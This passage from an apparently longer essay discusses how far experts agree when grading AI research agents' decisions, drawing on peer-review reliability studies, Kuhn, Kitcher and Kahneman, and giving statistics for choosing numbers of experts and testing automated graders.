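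Models from the same provider ranked the experiments more similarly than models from different providers did, much like human experts from one school of thought. The similarity could come from a shared preference or a shared mistake, since models from one provider probably have similar training.

The main limit of rTaste is that models produced every label, and no human researchers did the same task for comparison. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models that Kanke tested, so the 38% may partly reflect tastes the auditors and agents share. In a small check, the auditors caught 8 of 10 defects that Kanke planted in copies of experiments, and raised no false alarms on the 10 originals. This suggests that they can spot broken experiments, but not that they can identify which working experiments are valuable.

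### Expectations and values

Results can test what experts expect. In the earlier example, two experts put the chance that a bigger test would have found the effect at 75% and 25%, and someone could run that test. One outcome won't settle which expert forecasts better, because unlikely outcomes sometimes happen. But over a few hundred such forecasts, the better forecaster should have a clearly lower Brier score. A lab that wants to know whose expectations to trust could have its experts write down probabilities when they grade agents' decisions, then run some of the experiments the agents dropped.

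Results can't show which questions are worth answering. In rTaste, an experiment passed if its result met a numerical threshold, but somebody still had to judge whether the answer mattered, and that judgment often differed from the pass or fail result. Four agents tested nearly the same hypothesis, three with a threshold of 5 percentage points and one with a threshold of 8. Only the three with the lower threshold passed, although a later panel of model reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. Of the experiments that the auditors considered sound but that missed their threshold, the reviewers still found half informative, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis being tested.

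Seeing the results doesn't seem to make experts agree much more either, since they agree about finished papers only about as much as they do about grant proposals. Two experts could see the bigger test fail and still disagree about whether it was worth a week of the agent's time.

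## When a difference in taste is legitimate

Two experts can agree on the facts and results and still disagree about whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Some philosophers of science argue that neither has to be mistaken. Others reply that such disagreement does harm even when every expert is sensible and sincere. Both arguments could be right, because a disagreement in which neither expert is mistaken could still do harm when people act on their verdicts.

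### Shared criteria, different choices

Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five things scientists want from a theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new findings). He thinks that scientists share these criteria but that the criteria don't determine which theory to choose. Each criterion is imprecise, so people can apply it differently to the same case, and the criteria often conflict with one another.

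One of his examples is Copernicus's theory that the earth moves around the sun. It was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centered theory until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favored Ptolemy, because the physics of the time relied on a stationary earth to explain why stones fall and how water pumps work. Simplicity favored Copernicus in only one sense. He needed one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of its motion, while Ptolemy needed two, but predicting a planet's exact position took about as much work in either system. An astronomer could therefore reject Copernicus's theory without ignoring any of the criteria. Yet if every astronomer had done so, nobody would have improved the theory enough to make it more accurate than Ptolemy's.

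Kuhn's argument about theories seems to apply even better to research directions, because experts judging a direction have to rely heavily on its fruitfulness, which they have to guess before the work exists.

*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to calling such criteria "values", because the word suggests that people choose them freely. This is a fair warning, since other scientists don't need to respect a colleague's preference for theories proposed by friends.

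Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, uses Kuhn's argument against researchers who treat low reliability as proof that peer review is broken. These researchers study reviewers the way psychologists study tests, and some want a reliability of 0.8 or 0.9. Intelligence tests exceed 0.9, essay marking reaches about 0.6, and the Rorschach inkblot test about 0.2. The reliability of single reviewers of grant proposals was 0.19 to 0.37 in the studies Lee cites, which is close to that of the Rorschach test.

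But this comparison assumes that each submission has a single quality for reviewers to measure. Lee describes two ways good reviewers could disagree. An editor may deliberately pick a statistician and a subject specialist, who then judge different parts of the work. Reviewers may also agree that novelty matters but disagree about what counts as novel. In medicine, for instance, people who value novelty prefer trials in which a new therapy beats the standard one, while social scientists prefer a new effect to a repeat of an old study.

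If Lee is right, we would expect reviewers to disagree even when they rate a single criterion. Single-reviewer reliability was 0.17 for originality and 0.15 for methodology at the Australian Research Council, and 0.12 for significance at a journal of educational psychology. We would also expect reviewers to comment on different things, and in a study of over 400 reviews of 153 psychology manuscripts, two reviewers of the same manuscript rarely made the same critical points.

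Careless reading would also produce both results. Lee claims only that nobody has shown how much of the disagreement is reasonable, not that most of it is. Kuhn's argument is strongest during a scientific revolution, when the evidence for rival theories is mixed. Lee considers it an open question whether reviewers' disagreements are equally reasonable in calmer times.

The Norwegian grant data give some support to Lee. Hesselberg and colleagues expected reviewers chosen for their expertise in a proposal's subject to disagree less than general panel members, but these experts disagreed more, by about 15% of the average disagreement. If ignorance were the main cause of disagreement, the experts should have disagreed less, although they may have received the most complex proposals. In-depth reviews had about 6% less disagreement, so some disagreement probably comes from haste.

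### The luck of the reviewer draw

Cole, Cole and Simon (1981), in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, ran a study of grant proposals similar to the later NeurIPS experiments. They took 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, half of them funded, with 50 each in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. They sent each proposal to about four new reviewers and ranked the proposals in each field by average rating. Harnad (1985) discusses the study in detail in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*.

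They counted a funding decision as reversed if the proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. This happened to a quarter of the proposals. It would have happened to half if the rankings had been unrelated. They concluded that whether a proposal gets funded depends about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on "the luck of the reviewer draw".

Harnad thinks this language is too dramatic. The foundation's officers also read the reviewers' comments, and they weren't choosing from a set in which exactly half the proposals were fundable. The count of reversals also adds no information beyond the correlations between the old and new average ratings, which were 0.60, 0.66 and 0.62. The arithmetic supports him on the last point. If ratings are normally distributed, correlations of this size imply that 27% to 30% of proposals will switch halves,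 close to the 25% observed. Doubling the reviewers per proposal from four to eight would raise a correlation of 0.62 to about 0.77, but 22% of proposals would still switch halves.

According to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, Cole and his co-authors attributed the reviewers' disagreement partly to the difficulty of turning an opinion into a score and partly to different views of what good science is. They did not think the reviewers were biased or incompetent. In a comment on Cicchetti's *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (1991), Stephen Cole wrote that low reliability reflects how little scientists in any field agree about work at the frontier.

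That is plausible, but as at NeurIPS, a second set of ratings from different people can't separate real differences of opinion from passing errors.

### Why a field may need people to disagree

Getting all experts to agree might be a bad idea, even if it were possible. Kitcher argues in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community often does better when its members pursue different approaches, including some that look less promising.

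Suppose ten researchers can work on either of two approaches to a problem. Approach A has a 60% chance of being workable and approach B has a 40% chance, independently of each other. If an approach is workable, each person working on it has a 30% chance of solving the problem. If all ten choose A, the chance that somebody succeeds is

0.6 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 58%

If six choose A and four choose B, it is

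1 − [1 − 0.6 × (1 − 0.7⁶)] × [1 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.7⁴)] = 67%

The tenth person on A adds almost nothing, because nine others are already trying it. The first few people on B add a lot.

However, this is an argument for *working* on different things, and people can do that without disagreeing. All ten researchers could think A is the better bet, and four could choose B because it is less crowded. Kitcher argues that the desire for credit can push scientists to spread out. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) argues that the custom of giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first helps distribute scientists well. Kuhn relied instead on differences in judgment, because scientists who all weighed the criteria identically would all abandon a struggling theory at the same moment.

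So division of labor shows that "which approach is more likely to work?" and "should somebody try this?" are different questions, and experts who answer different ones can give different scores without disagreeing. It doesn't show that an expert who prefers B is right about its chances.

It's also a reason to be careful with averages. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so funders who go by the average score are less likely to fund them. The same could happen with AI agents. If a lab trains an agent on experts' average grades and then runs a thousand copies, they may all make the choice that the fewest experts object to. That may be fine for one agent with one week, but with a thousand it would be like putting all ten researchers on A.

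Cortes and Lawrence add that inconsistent errors can be less harmful than consistent ones. If two committees both accepted the papers with the most references, they would agree perfectly and both be wrong. Reviewers will make some errors, and variation between committees can at least prevent those errors from always excluding the same kind of paper.

For example, suppose each committee has an even chance of wrongly rejecting a certain kind of good paper. If committees err independently, only one such paper in eight will still be unpublished after three attempts. If they all share the same prejudice, they will reject the same half every time. Rejected papers do get other chances, and of the 680 rejected NeurIPS 2014 submissions that Cortes and Lawrence traced, 427 appeared at other venues. But this argument only compares independent and shared errors when the number of errors is the same,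 and it is weaker when there is no second attempt.

### The case against tolerating it

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein object to differences between judges even when each judge is reasonable. Suppose two people commit the same crime, and one gets a year in prison while the other gets five because they came before different judges. Both judges may be sincere and able to give good reasons, but the second defendant still serves four more years for a reason unrelated to the crime.

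They also argue that noise is harmful because errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. When one underwriter at an insurance company charges too much, the company loses a customer, and when another charges too little, it loses money on the policy. Both mistakes hurt the company even if the average price is right. In their formula, noise adds to the total error in the same way as bias, regardless of anyone's motives.

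People tend not to notice the problem because an expert rarely sees what a colleague would have said about the same case. At one insurer that Kahneman and his co-authors studied, executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

Someone who holds this position can also answer the argument from variety. A court may benefit from having judges with different outlooks, but a defendant who gets only one judge doesn't. If variety is valuable, several people with different outlooks should judge each case together.

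Hesselberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about grants. They accept that some disagreement is legitimate, but they argue that the process lacks legitimacy if a different set of reviewers would probably have reversed the decision, whatever the cause of the disagreement. They compare such a process to a thermometer that gives two readings of the same body temperature, moments apart, that differ by 3 °C. Nobody can trust that thermometer, however good the reason for the difference.

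Lee largely concedes this. The choice of which opinions decide the outcome can be arbitrary even if no reviewer's opinion is. But making reviewers agree isn't the only remedy. Leading journals in astronomy and physics reduce the effect of that choice by accepting 75% to 90% of submissions. In psychology and philosophy, where leading journals reject far more, authors have many good journals to try. Stephen Cole preferred the physicists' approach because readers can ignore the papers they don't find useful.

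### When the aim is to measure an agent

The complaint about fairness mostly disappears when experts grade an AI agent to measure its judgment. Unlike a grant applicant or a criminal defendant, the agent doesn't lose money or freedom when it gets a harsh rater. Nobody has to reach a single verdict on each decision, either. If half the experts give a long shot a 5 and half give it a 1, the average is 3, the same as for a decision that everyone considers mediocre. A funder has to say yes or no to both, but someone measuring the agent can report that the experts split on one and agreed on the other.

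The complaint about cost still applies, but in a different form. One-off errors average out over many decisions, but a rater's preference about one of the agent's habits can affect the grades every time the habit appears. Suppose an agent often abandons work that is going badly, and experts' liking for this varies with a standard deviation of half a point. If three experts grade those decisions, their average will typically be about 0.3 points away from the average across all experts, whether they grade forty decisions or four thousand. With thirty experts, the gap would be about 0.1 points.

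Legitimate differences in taste make the measurement depend on who the raters are, though they don't make it unfair. Having the same experts grade two agents removes differences in leniency from the comparison, but the comparison still favors the agent that takes more risks if the experts happen to like risk. A lab that uses the grades to decide which agent to release is making the kind of decision that Kahneman and his co-authors worry about.

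### Agreeing on the weights

A middle position lets experts judge each criterion for themselves but not decide how much each one counts. Suppose two experts agree that a proposal deserves a 5 for novelty and a 2 for tractability. If one gives novelty 70% of the weight and the other gives it 30%, their overall scores are 4.1 and 2.9. With an agreed weight of 50%, both scores are 3.5.

*Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* (Lee, 2015) examines how reviewers turn several different qualities into one number. The NIH asks reviewers to score criteria such as innovation and approach (the methods), but lets them decide how much each criterion counts toward the overall score. In an analysis of 32,546 applications, a one-point change in the approach score was associated with almost five times as large a change in the overall score as a one-point change in the innovation score.

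Lee defines commensuration bias as reviewers' weights, taken together, working against the aims of science. By this definition, reviewers can all agree and still be biased. The NIH says it wants to support creative discoveries, so giving innovation so little weight looks like an example. But unsound methods can ruin any project, and the figures alone don't show the right ratio.

Institutions can respond to these differences by telling reviewers how to weight each criterion, or by reserving some places for proposals that score very highly on an undervalued one. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that NeurIPS reviewers score clarity, rigor, significance and originality separately, and that the program committee decide how to combine the scores.

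The committee could also learn the weights from reviews. In *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2021) look for a single rule that turns criteria scores into overall scores as close as possible to those the reviewers gave. The rule can take any form, as long as a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall score.

The result depends on how "as close as possible" is measured. Suppose three reviewers give a paper identical criteria scores but overall scores of 2, 4 and 5. A rule that minimizes the squared gaps gives the paper the mean, 3.7. If the third reviewer exaggerates and gives it a 10, the mean rises to 5.3. A rule that minimizes the absolute gaps gives it the median, which is 4 in both cases. Noothigattu and colleagues require a rule to follow the reviewers when they are unanimous, to never place a paper below another with plainly worse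 overall scores, and to prevent reviewers from pulling the result towards their own opinion by exaggerating. They prove that, within a broad family of ways to measure the gaps, only the sum of absolute gaps meets all three requirements.

They applied the method to reviews from IJCAI 2017, a large AI conference. Technical quality and significance strongly influenced the learned overall score. Writing and relevance mattered mainly when they were very poor.

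A learned rule treats papers more equally, but it uses the weights reviewers already have. If most reviewers undervalue novelty, the rule will undervalue it in every paper, which is the kind of consistent error Cortes and Lawrence warn about. Choosing weights to serve a stated aim avoids this, but someone has to choose the aim.

Fixing the weights may also reduce disagreement less than expected. If different weights were the main cause, reviewers should agree much more on each criterion than on the overall score. At the Australian Research Council, they agreed slightly less on individual criteria (0.15 to 0.17) than overall (0.19 to 0.21). The experts who compared AI-written proposals for Chen and colleagues also agreed no more on narrow questions than on overall quality. Fixed weights would address disagreements between experts who want different things from research, which make up about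 a fifth of the disagreements in TASTE. They would do little to resolve disagreements caused by different predictions, because scoring tractability already involves making a prediction.

### A working test

These arguments suggest four conditions for calling a difference between two experts' ratings legitimate:

- **It survives correction of the facts.** Both experts keep their ratings after seeing what the log contains and what earlier work has found.
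- **It is stable.** Each expert would give much the same rating next month, and would apply the same standard to similar decisions.
- **A recognized aim of the research can justify it.** Wanting a new discovery and wanting a dependable answer both qualify. Liking the agent's prose style doesn't.
- **The instructions had not already settled it.** The researchers in TASTE were told not to mark proposals down for easily fixed details. One who did so anyway was making an error, even if that would be a sensible standard elsewhere.

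The condition about aims is the easiest to abuse, because a clever expert can connect almost any preference to some respectable aim. It helps to check whether the expert applies the aim consistently. An expert who cites discovery as the reason for marking down an agent that abandoned a long shot should also mark down an agent that never tried one.

For the agent that dropped its ambitious idea after one small test, the scores of 2 and 4 could differ for several reasons, and the test treats them differently:

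| Reason for the difference | Legitimate? |
|---|---|
| One expert missed that the test used only twenty examples | No, because the facts correct it |
| One expert was tired | No, because it isn't stable |
| One expert grades everything harshly | Not if the instructions define each grade; otherwise it may be a real difference in standards |
| They expect different results from a bigger test | Yes, until somebody runs the test |
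| One would risk the week on a discovery and the other wants a safe result | Yes, unless the task says which to prefer |

Given the evidence in the log, two experts can reasonably expect different results. If someone then runs the bigger test and finds a clear effect, an expert who still insists there was nothing to find no longer meets the condition about facts. That expert could still defend the agent's decision to drop the idea, because it may have been reasonable given what the agent knew at the time. The instructions should therefore specify whether experts should grade the decision by what the agent knew or by how things turned out.

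When two experts want different things, whether their difference is legitimate also depends on the lab's instructions. Suppose the lab had told both of them that the agent's user needed a dependable answer by the end of the week. An expert who still gave the decision a 2 because the long shot was more exciting would be grading a different task from the one the lab set. If the lab had asked only whether the agent showed good research judgment, that expert's 2 would be as legitimate as the other's 4.

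## How much agreement makes ratings usable

How much experts need to agree depends on what their ratings are used for, so no single cut-off fits every use. Suppose a single expert's grades have a reliability of 0.30, roughly what studies of conference papers and grant proposals found. One such grade is a poor guide to whether an agent made a good decision, but a few hundred can show which of two agents decides better, as long as they come from enough different experts.

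### Where the usual cut-offs come from

The best-known labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They also called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them only to help discuss one example, in which two neurologists sorted the same patients into four classes by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the patients from Winnipeg and 48% of those from New Orleans. The kappas were 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair". That label may be reasonable, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide whether one neurologist can safely diagnose alone.

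Klaus Krippendorff's cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.80 come from content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.80 to a remark in his 1980 textbook that correlations between two variables tended to be insignificant when the coding was less reliable than that. Values between 0.667 and 0.80 allowed tentative conclusions. This advice is useful for finding correlations between two hand-coded variables, but people who grade agents usually have a different goal.

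Cicchetti wrote *Guidelines, criteria, and rules of thumb* (1994) to help clinicians choose psychological tests. He set cut-offs for the intraclass correlation (ICC) at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75. In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (2016), Koo and Li set them at 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90, although they also write that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability.

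These scales disagree about the same numbers:

| Scale | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch (kappa) | Fair | Substantial | Substantial |
| Krippendorff (alpha) | Too low | Too low | Tentative conclusions only |
| Cicchetti (ICC) | Poor | Good | Excellent |
| Koo and Li (ICC) | Poor | Moderate | Good |

The same ratings can pass or fail on the same scale, depending on whether researchers apply it to one rater or to the average of several. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of scans of repaired heel fractures, used Cicchetti's 0.60 as the minimum reliability for the average of its raters. That was sensible because the researchers expected several people to score each scan in practice. But an average of three raters reaches 0.60 when a single rater has a reliability of only 0.33, which is poor on Cicchetti's scale.

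None of the cut-offs reflects the consequences of a wrong rating. Craggs and Wood (2005), in *Evaluating Discourse and Dialogue Coding Schemes*, conclude that there are no "magic thresholds" and that researchers have to decide whether agreement is high enough for the intended use. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics teaching page from the University of York, gives the same advice. The advice is correct, but readers still have to work out how much agreement each use requires, which is the hard part.

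### Judging one decision

When a decision depends on a single grade, error in that grade affects the decision directly. For example, a lab might use a grade to judge whether an agent was right to drop its most ambitious idea, or use experts' grades as the correct answers in a test.

The table assumes that a single expert's grades have a reliability of 0.30 and a standard deviation of one point. The reliability of each average comes from the Spearman–Brown formula.

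| Experts per decision | Reliability of their average | 95% margin of error, in points | Chance of putting two random decisions in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | ±1.6 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.56 | ±0.9 | 77% |
| 6 | 0.72 | ±0.7 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.81 | ±0.5 | 86% |
| 21 | 0.90 | ±0.4 | 90% |

("Right" here means the order that a very large group of similar experts would choose, on average.)

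One expert's grade could easily be off by more than a point, so it's useful for little more than picking out decisions that deserve a second look. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 takes six experts, 0.80 takes ten and 0.90 takes twenty-one. Even with twenty-one, the average grade will put one in ten random pairs of decisions in the wrong order. That may not matter much, since most of those pairs will be close in quality.

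The number of experts needed to reach a target reliability *R* is

k = [R / (1 − R)] × [(1 − r) / r]

where *r* is the reliability of one expert. The answer is very sensitive to *r*, which small studies measure badly. If three experts grade 40 unrelated decisions and the estimate of *r* is 0.30, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.50. The number of experts needed for 0.80 could then be anywhere from 4 to 36. With 100 decisions, the range narrows to between 6 and 20. This is a good reason to follow Koo and Li's advice and judge reliability by its confidence interval instead of the estimate alone.

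People who use averaged ratings should also report how reliable the average is. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) point out that many studies of language data average several people's ratings but report only the reliability of one person's ratings. Their main example is WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people rated for similarity in meaning. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, but researchers use only the average of all 13, which had a reliability of 0.95. To check the method, Wong and Paritosh collected two new sets of ratings, each with 13 per pair. The two sets of averages agreed at 0.94. Using just two ratings per pair, the Spearman–Brown formula closely predicted how reliability rises as more ratings are averaged.

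They recommend reporting both numbers, because the higher one describes the data that people will use and the lower one describes the rating process. A low value for the rating process may mean that the instructions are unclear. Twenty-one careless experts could also produce an average with a reliability of 0.90, but giving a few of them more time would be cheaper.

Wong and Paritosh leave open whether the usual labels should apply to averages. It seems better to label neither number and to report the margin of error, which readers can compare with the error they can tolerate.

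### Comparing two agents

To compare two agents, a lab needs only the difference between their average grades, and some errors cancel in that difference. An expert's leniency cancels if that expert grades both agents equally often. If both agents work on the same research questions, some of the effect of question difficulty cancels too. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) derives this for tests in which language models answer the same items. The cancellation will be weaker for research agents, because two agents given the same question may be working on very different problems by the third day.

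Passing errors and opinions about particular decisions average out over many grades, but an expert's liking for one agent's general style doesn't.

If every expert grades both agents equally often, and the decisions are otherwise unrelated, then

variance of the measured gap = V_style / E + 2 × V_items / N + 2 × V_rest / M

Here E is the number of experts, N the number of decisions per agent and M the number of grades per agent. V_style is the variance among experts in how much they prefer one agent's style to the other's. V_items is the variance in shared quality among an agent's decisions, and V_rest is the variance of everything else in a grade except leniency.

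The first term contains only the number of experts, so more decisions can't reduce it. The table shows the result with made-up variances of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.50, in that order:

| Experts | Decisions per agent | Grades per agent | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40, each graded by all three | 120 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4,000, each graded by all three | 12,000 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 10, each graded by all twelve | 120 | 0.30 |
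| 12 | 120, each graded by one expert | 120 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 120, each graded by one expert | 120 | 0.15 |

With three experts, collecting a hundred times as many grades barely helps. Thirty experts who give 120 grades per agent can detect a gap between the agents much more reliably than three who give 12,000. A gap has to be about twice its standard error to stand out from chance, so the three experts could not reliably detect a half-point gap no matter how many grades they gave.

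Style matters less if the lab cares only about those three experts, perhaps because the agent will work only for them. Their preferences are then part of what the lab wants to measure, but the lab can't claim that experts in general would prefer the winning agent. Koo and Li likewise distinguish raters who stand for a larger group from raters who are "the only raters of interest".

*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports a case in which the choice of raters decided the winner. Three annotators rated the emojis that several language models produced for 290 sentences. Gemma-3-27B came first overall, but Claude-3-Haiku would have won without the first annotator's ratings, and Mistral-Large without the third's. Claude-3-Haiku's position ranged from first to last. The paper estimates that a reliability of 0.80 would take 27 annotators, and that three could not reach it however many sentences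 they rated.

The emoji case is extreme because the choice of emojis depends heavily on taste and the models differed so little that they accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in ratings. Chen and colleagues' ranking of idea-writing systems hardly changed when they dropped half the experts, but they started with 105 experts and their systems differed widely. Two versions of the same research agent may well be closer to the emoji case.

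### More decisions or more experts

A team with a fixed budget can grade more decisions or collect more grades for each one. Grading new decisions usually gives a more precise estimate of an agent's average, because a second grade of the same decision reduces the rater's error but not the error from having picked an unusual decision. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* proves that the average is most precise when no item appears twice. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt, who found that labeling more items can work better than relabeling the same ones when people compare two options and the budget is large enough.

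*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for a practical task. The researchers paid online workers to help check descriptions of what individual neurons in a neural network respond to. At most budgets, error was lowest with one or two workers per input. The researchers chose two workers for each of 90 inputs.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) seems to point the other way. It accounts for raters' habits carrying over from item to item, whereas simpler methods treat each rating as if it came from a new person. This raised both the budget needed for a significant result and the best number of raters per item, which went from 40 to 100 in DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 in a dataset of toxicity ratings.

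These results are compatible because the number of experts and the number of grades per decision are separate choices. Lasting habits are a reason to recruit more experts, but not always a reason to have them all grade the same decisions. In the table above, the best design has thirty experts but only one grade per decision. Several grades per decision are worth collecting when each decision needs its own dependable grade, or when the team wants to measure how much experts disagree.

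A team can spread its grades across too many experts. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found that using more judges made the ranking worse when there were few comparisons in total, and better when there were many. The paper's method has to learn something about each judge separately, and a handful of comparisons per judge isn't enough for that. A simple average avoids the problem if every expert grades both agents equally often, but a team that wants to correct for leniency or give some experts more weight will run into it.

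Reading time also adds to the cost. An expert who grades four decisions from a long agent log may need to read nearly as much of it as one who grades forty, so hiring thirty experts to grade four decisions each could cost several times as much as hiring three to grade forty each. Covering several logs also helps, because decisions within a log are related. A reasonable compromise is to give each expert a few complete logs, with both agents equally represented, and to spend any extra money on new experts and new logs.

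The size of each source of variance differs from task to task, so it makes sense to measure them first. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) did so for MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. In a pilot with 30 questions, differences between questions appeared to cause about 80% of the variance. The researchers therefore spent their budget on more questions first, and tried different prompt wordings only after the questions ran out. This roughly halved the error. A pilot is even more useful when each grade takes an expert half an hour than when it takes a cheap call to a language model, as in this study.

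### How well an automated grader can agree with experts

Labs want to replace some of this work with language models that grade agent decisions. They test such a grader by comparing its grades with experts' grades. The grader can agree with the experts more than they agree with each other, and the same was true of the novelty measure by Liu and colleagues.

With a reliability of 0.30, the grades of two experts have a correlation of 0.30. Now take a grader that captures shared quality perfectly. The only thing its grades have in common with an expert's is shared quality, so the covariance between the two is V_shared. Dividing this by the two standard deviations gives

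correlation with one expert = V_shared / (√V_shared × √V_total) = √(V_shared / V_total) = √0.30 = 0.55

If the expert instead picks the better of two random decisions, the perfect grader will agree with that choice 68% of the time, and a second expert will agree 60% of the time.

A grader can agree with individual experts more closely than they agree with each other, just as the average grade of a group of experts can. At the same reliability, the average grade of three experts has a correlation of 0.41 with a fourth expert's, and the average of ten has a correlation of 0.49 with an eleventh's.

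Chen and colleagues may have found an example. Their experts agreed with each other on the better proposal 56.8% of the time, and the best language model they tested matched the experts' choices 72.6% of the time. But the second figure is what Chen and colleagues call "soft accuracy", which may not count ties the same way, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

A grader could exceed 0.55 with one expert by also learning that expert's stable preferences. If the expert's grades for the same decisions on two occasions correlate at 0.60, the limit is √0.60, or about 0.77. Such a grader would imitate that expert well but might be a worse guide to what other experts think.

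The same formula can correct a grader's measured score. Dividing the grader's correlation with single experts by the square root of the experts' reliability estimates its correlation with shared quality. For example, if the reliability is 0.30, a measured correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.40 / √0.30 = 0.73. The result depends a lot on the reliability estimate. It would be 0.89 if the reliability were 0.20, and 0.63 if it were 0.40.

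The correction also can't remove mistakes that experts share, such as overrating tidy logs. *Agreement Is Not Quality*, by Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, reports signs of shared mistakes. Three trained people and five language models labeled 2,560 messages from teachers with codes from a list of 72. The models' codes overlapped with the people's much less (0.30 on average) than the people's did with each other (0.52), so by the usual standard the models had done worse. But another expert, who compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing their source, preferred the people's codes 51.5% of the time and the models' 48.5%, a difference well within chance. For several codes, this expert rejected an interpretation that the people shared. This is one expert's opinion, and another might have sided with the people, but it does show that low agreement with human raters isn't enough to reject a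 grader.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) is a statistical test of whether an automated judge can stand in for human annotators when each annotator has labeled only a few items. In simulations, judges that should have failed passed less than 5% of the time, across all the numbers of annotators and labels tried. Panels larger than three brought only modest gains. The test needed more items when labels were yes or no, or when each item had few labels. It still outperformed older tests when each simulated annotator was biased towards certain labels.

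### When disagreement misleads a trained grader

Craggs and Wood argue against training a system on imperfect data, because the system will copy the annotators' inconsistencies. Reidsma and Carletta tested this in a simulation, where they knew the true labels.

They created 3,000 examples, each with one feature and one of five labels. They added errors to the labels, like those a human annotator might make, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the examples. They tested the network on the other 1,000 twice, once against the labels with errors and once against the true ones. They repeated this for kappas between 0 and 1 and for features that predicted the label weakly or strongly.

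Random label errors had little effect on what the network learned, even at very low kappas. Its true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy because it sometimes gave the right answer where the test label was wrong.

When the simulated annotator instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Because the test labels had the same flaw, the network's measured accuracy was higher than its true accuracy. If the feature was a very strong predictor, this overestimate occurred only at kappas below about 0.55. With a moderate or strong predictor, it occurred at kappas that researchers usually tolerate (0.67 to 0.80), and with a weak one it could occur even above 0.80.

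Ratings with low reliability can do limited harm if the disagreement is random, but even highly reliable ratings can mislead if the disagreement follows a pattern. The difference arises because learning systems pick up patterns, including an annotator's habits. This explanation probably applies to agent decisions too, although the exact thresholds, which come from one simple simulation, won't.

Random error still increases the number of decisions a lab needs. If a feature predicts grades only weakly, learning about it from grades with a reliability of 0.30 takes about 3.3 times (1 / 0.30) as many decisions as learning from grades without error. A lab with 150 graded decisions would notice the difference, though one with 2,000 might not. With three grades per decision, the lab would need only 1.8 times as many decisions, but 5.3 times as many grades instead of 3.3. A lab that can easily find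 new decisions is therefore better off collecting one grade for each.

Patterned disagreement is harder to deal with. Suppose one expert who dislikes abandoning failing experiments provides most of the grades for both training and testing. The grader will learn to mark agents down for abandoning experiments, and it will score well because the test grades reflect the same preference. More grades from that expert would only reinforce the habit. Keeping only the decisions that experts agree on, as TASTE did with its pairs of proposals, wouldn't help if the experts who agree share the habit. The best protection is to test the grader against experts who had no part in its training, preferably from a different lab or school of thought.

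Reidsma and Carletta also suggest taking only the items on which two annotators disagreed and testing whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. If it does, the disagreement has a pattern. This check can't work for yes-or-no verdicts, because when two annotators disagree, one's label always determines the other's. With more than two labels, the test has to account for the annotators' labels never matching on these items. Finding no pattern is only weak reassurance, since a pattern can go undetected in a small dataset.

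Averaging ratings reduces error, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but when experts differ in taste, the average may match nobody's view. Suppose experts who like risk give agent X an average of 3.8 and cautious experts give it 2.6, while both groups give agent Y 3.2. If the groups are the same size, the agents tie at 3.2. A lab that sees only the overall averages will think it doesn't matter which agent it picks, although each group has a clear preference. Whoever publishes the ratings should report each group's results separately, or at least how widely the grades spread, and say who the experts were. Otherwise, a lab with a different mix of experts can't tell whether the result applies to it.

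### A procedure for grading agent decisions

A team that is about to have experts grade agent decisions could proceed as follows:

1. **Decide what the grades are for.** Write down how large an error would change what the team does. For example, a gap of less than 0.3 points might not affect which agent it chooses.
2. **Settle in the instructions what the team already knows it wants.** Define each grade, say whether to judge a decision by what the agent knew at the time, and say how much a safe result is worth compared with a possible discovery.
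3. **Run a pilot.** Have at least three experts independently grade the same decisions, ideally about 100 from ten or more logs. A few weeks later, have them grade some of the decisions again without seeing their first grades.
4. **Look for correctable errors.** Where grades are far apart, give both experts a checked list of the facts and let them revise. Keep the original grades too, and fix any instruction that caused confusion.
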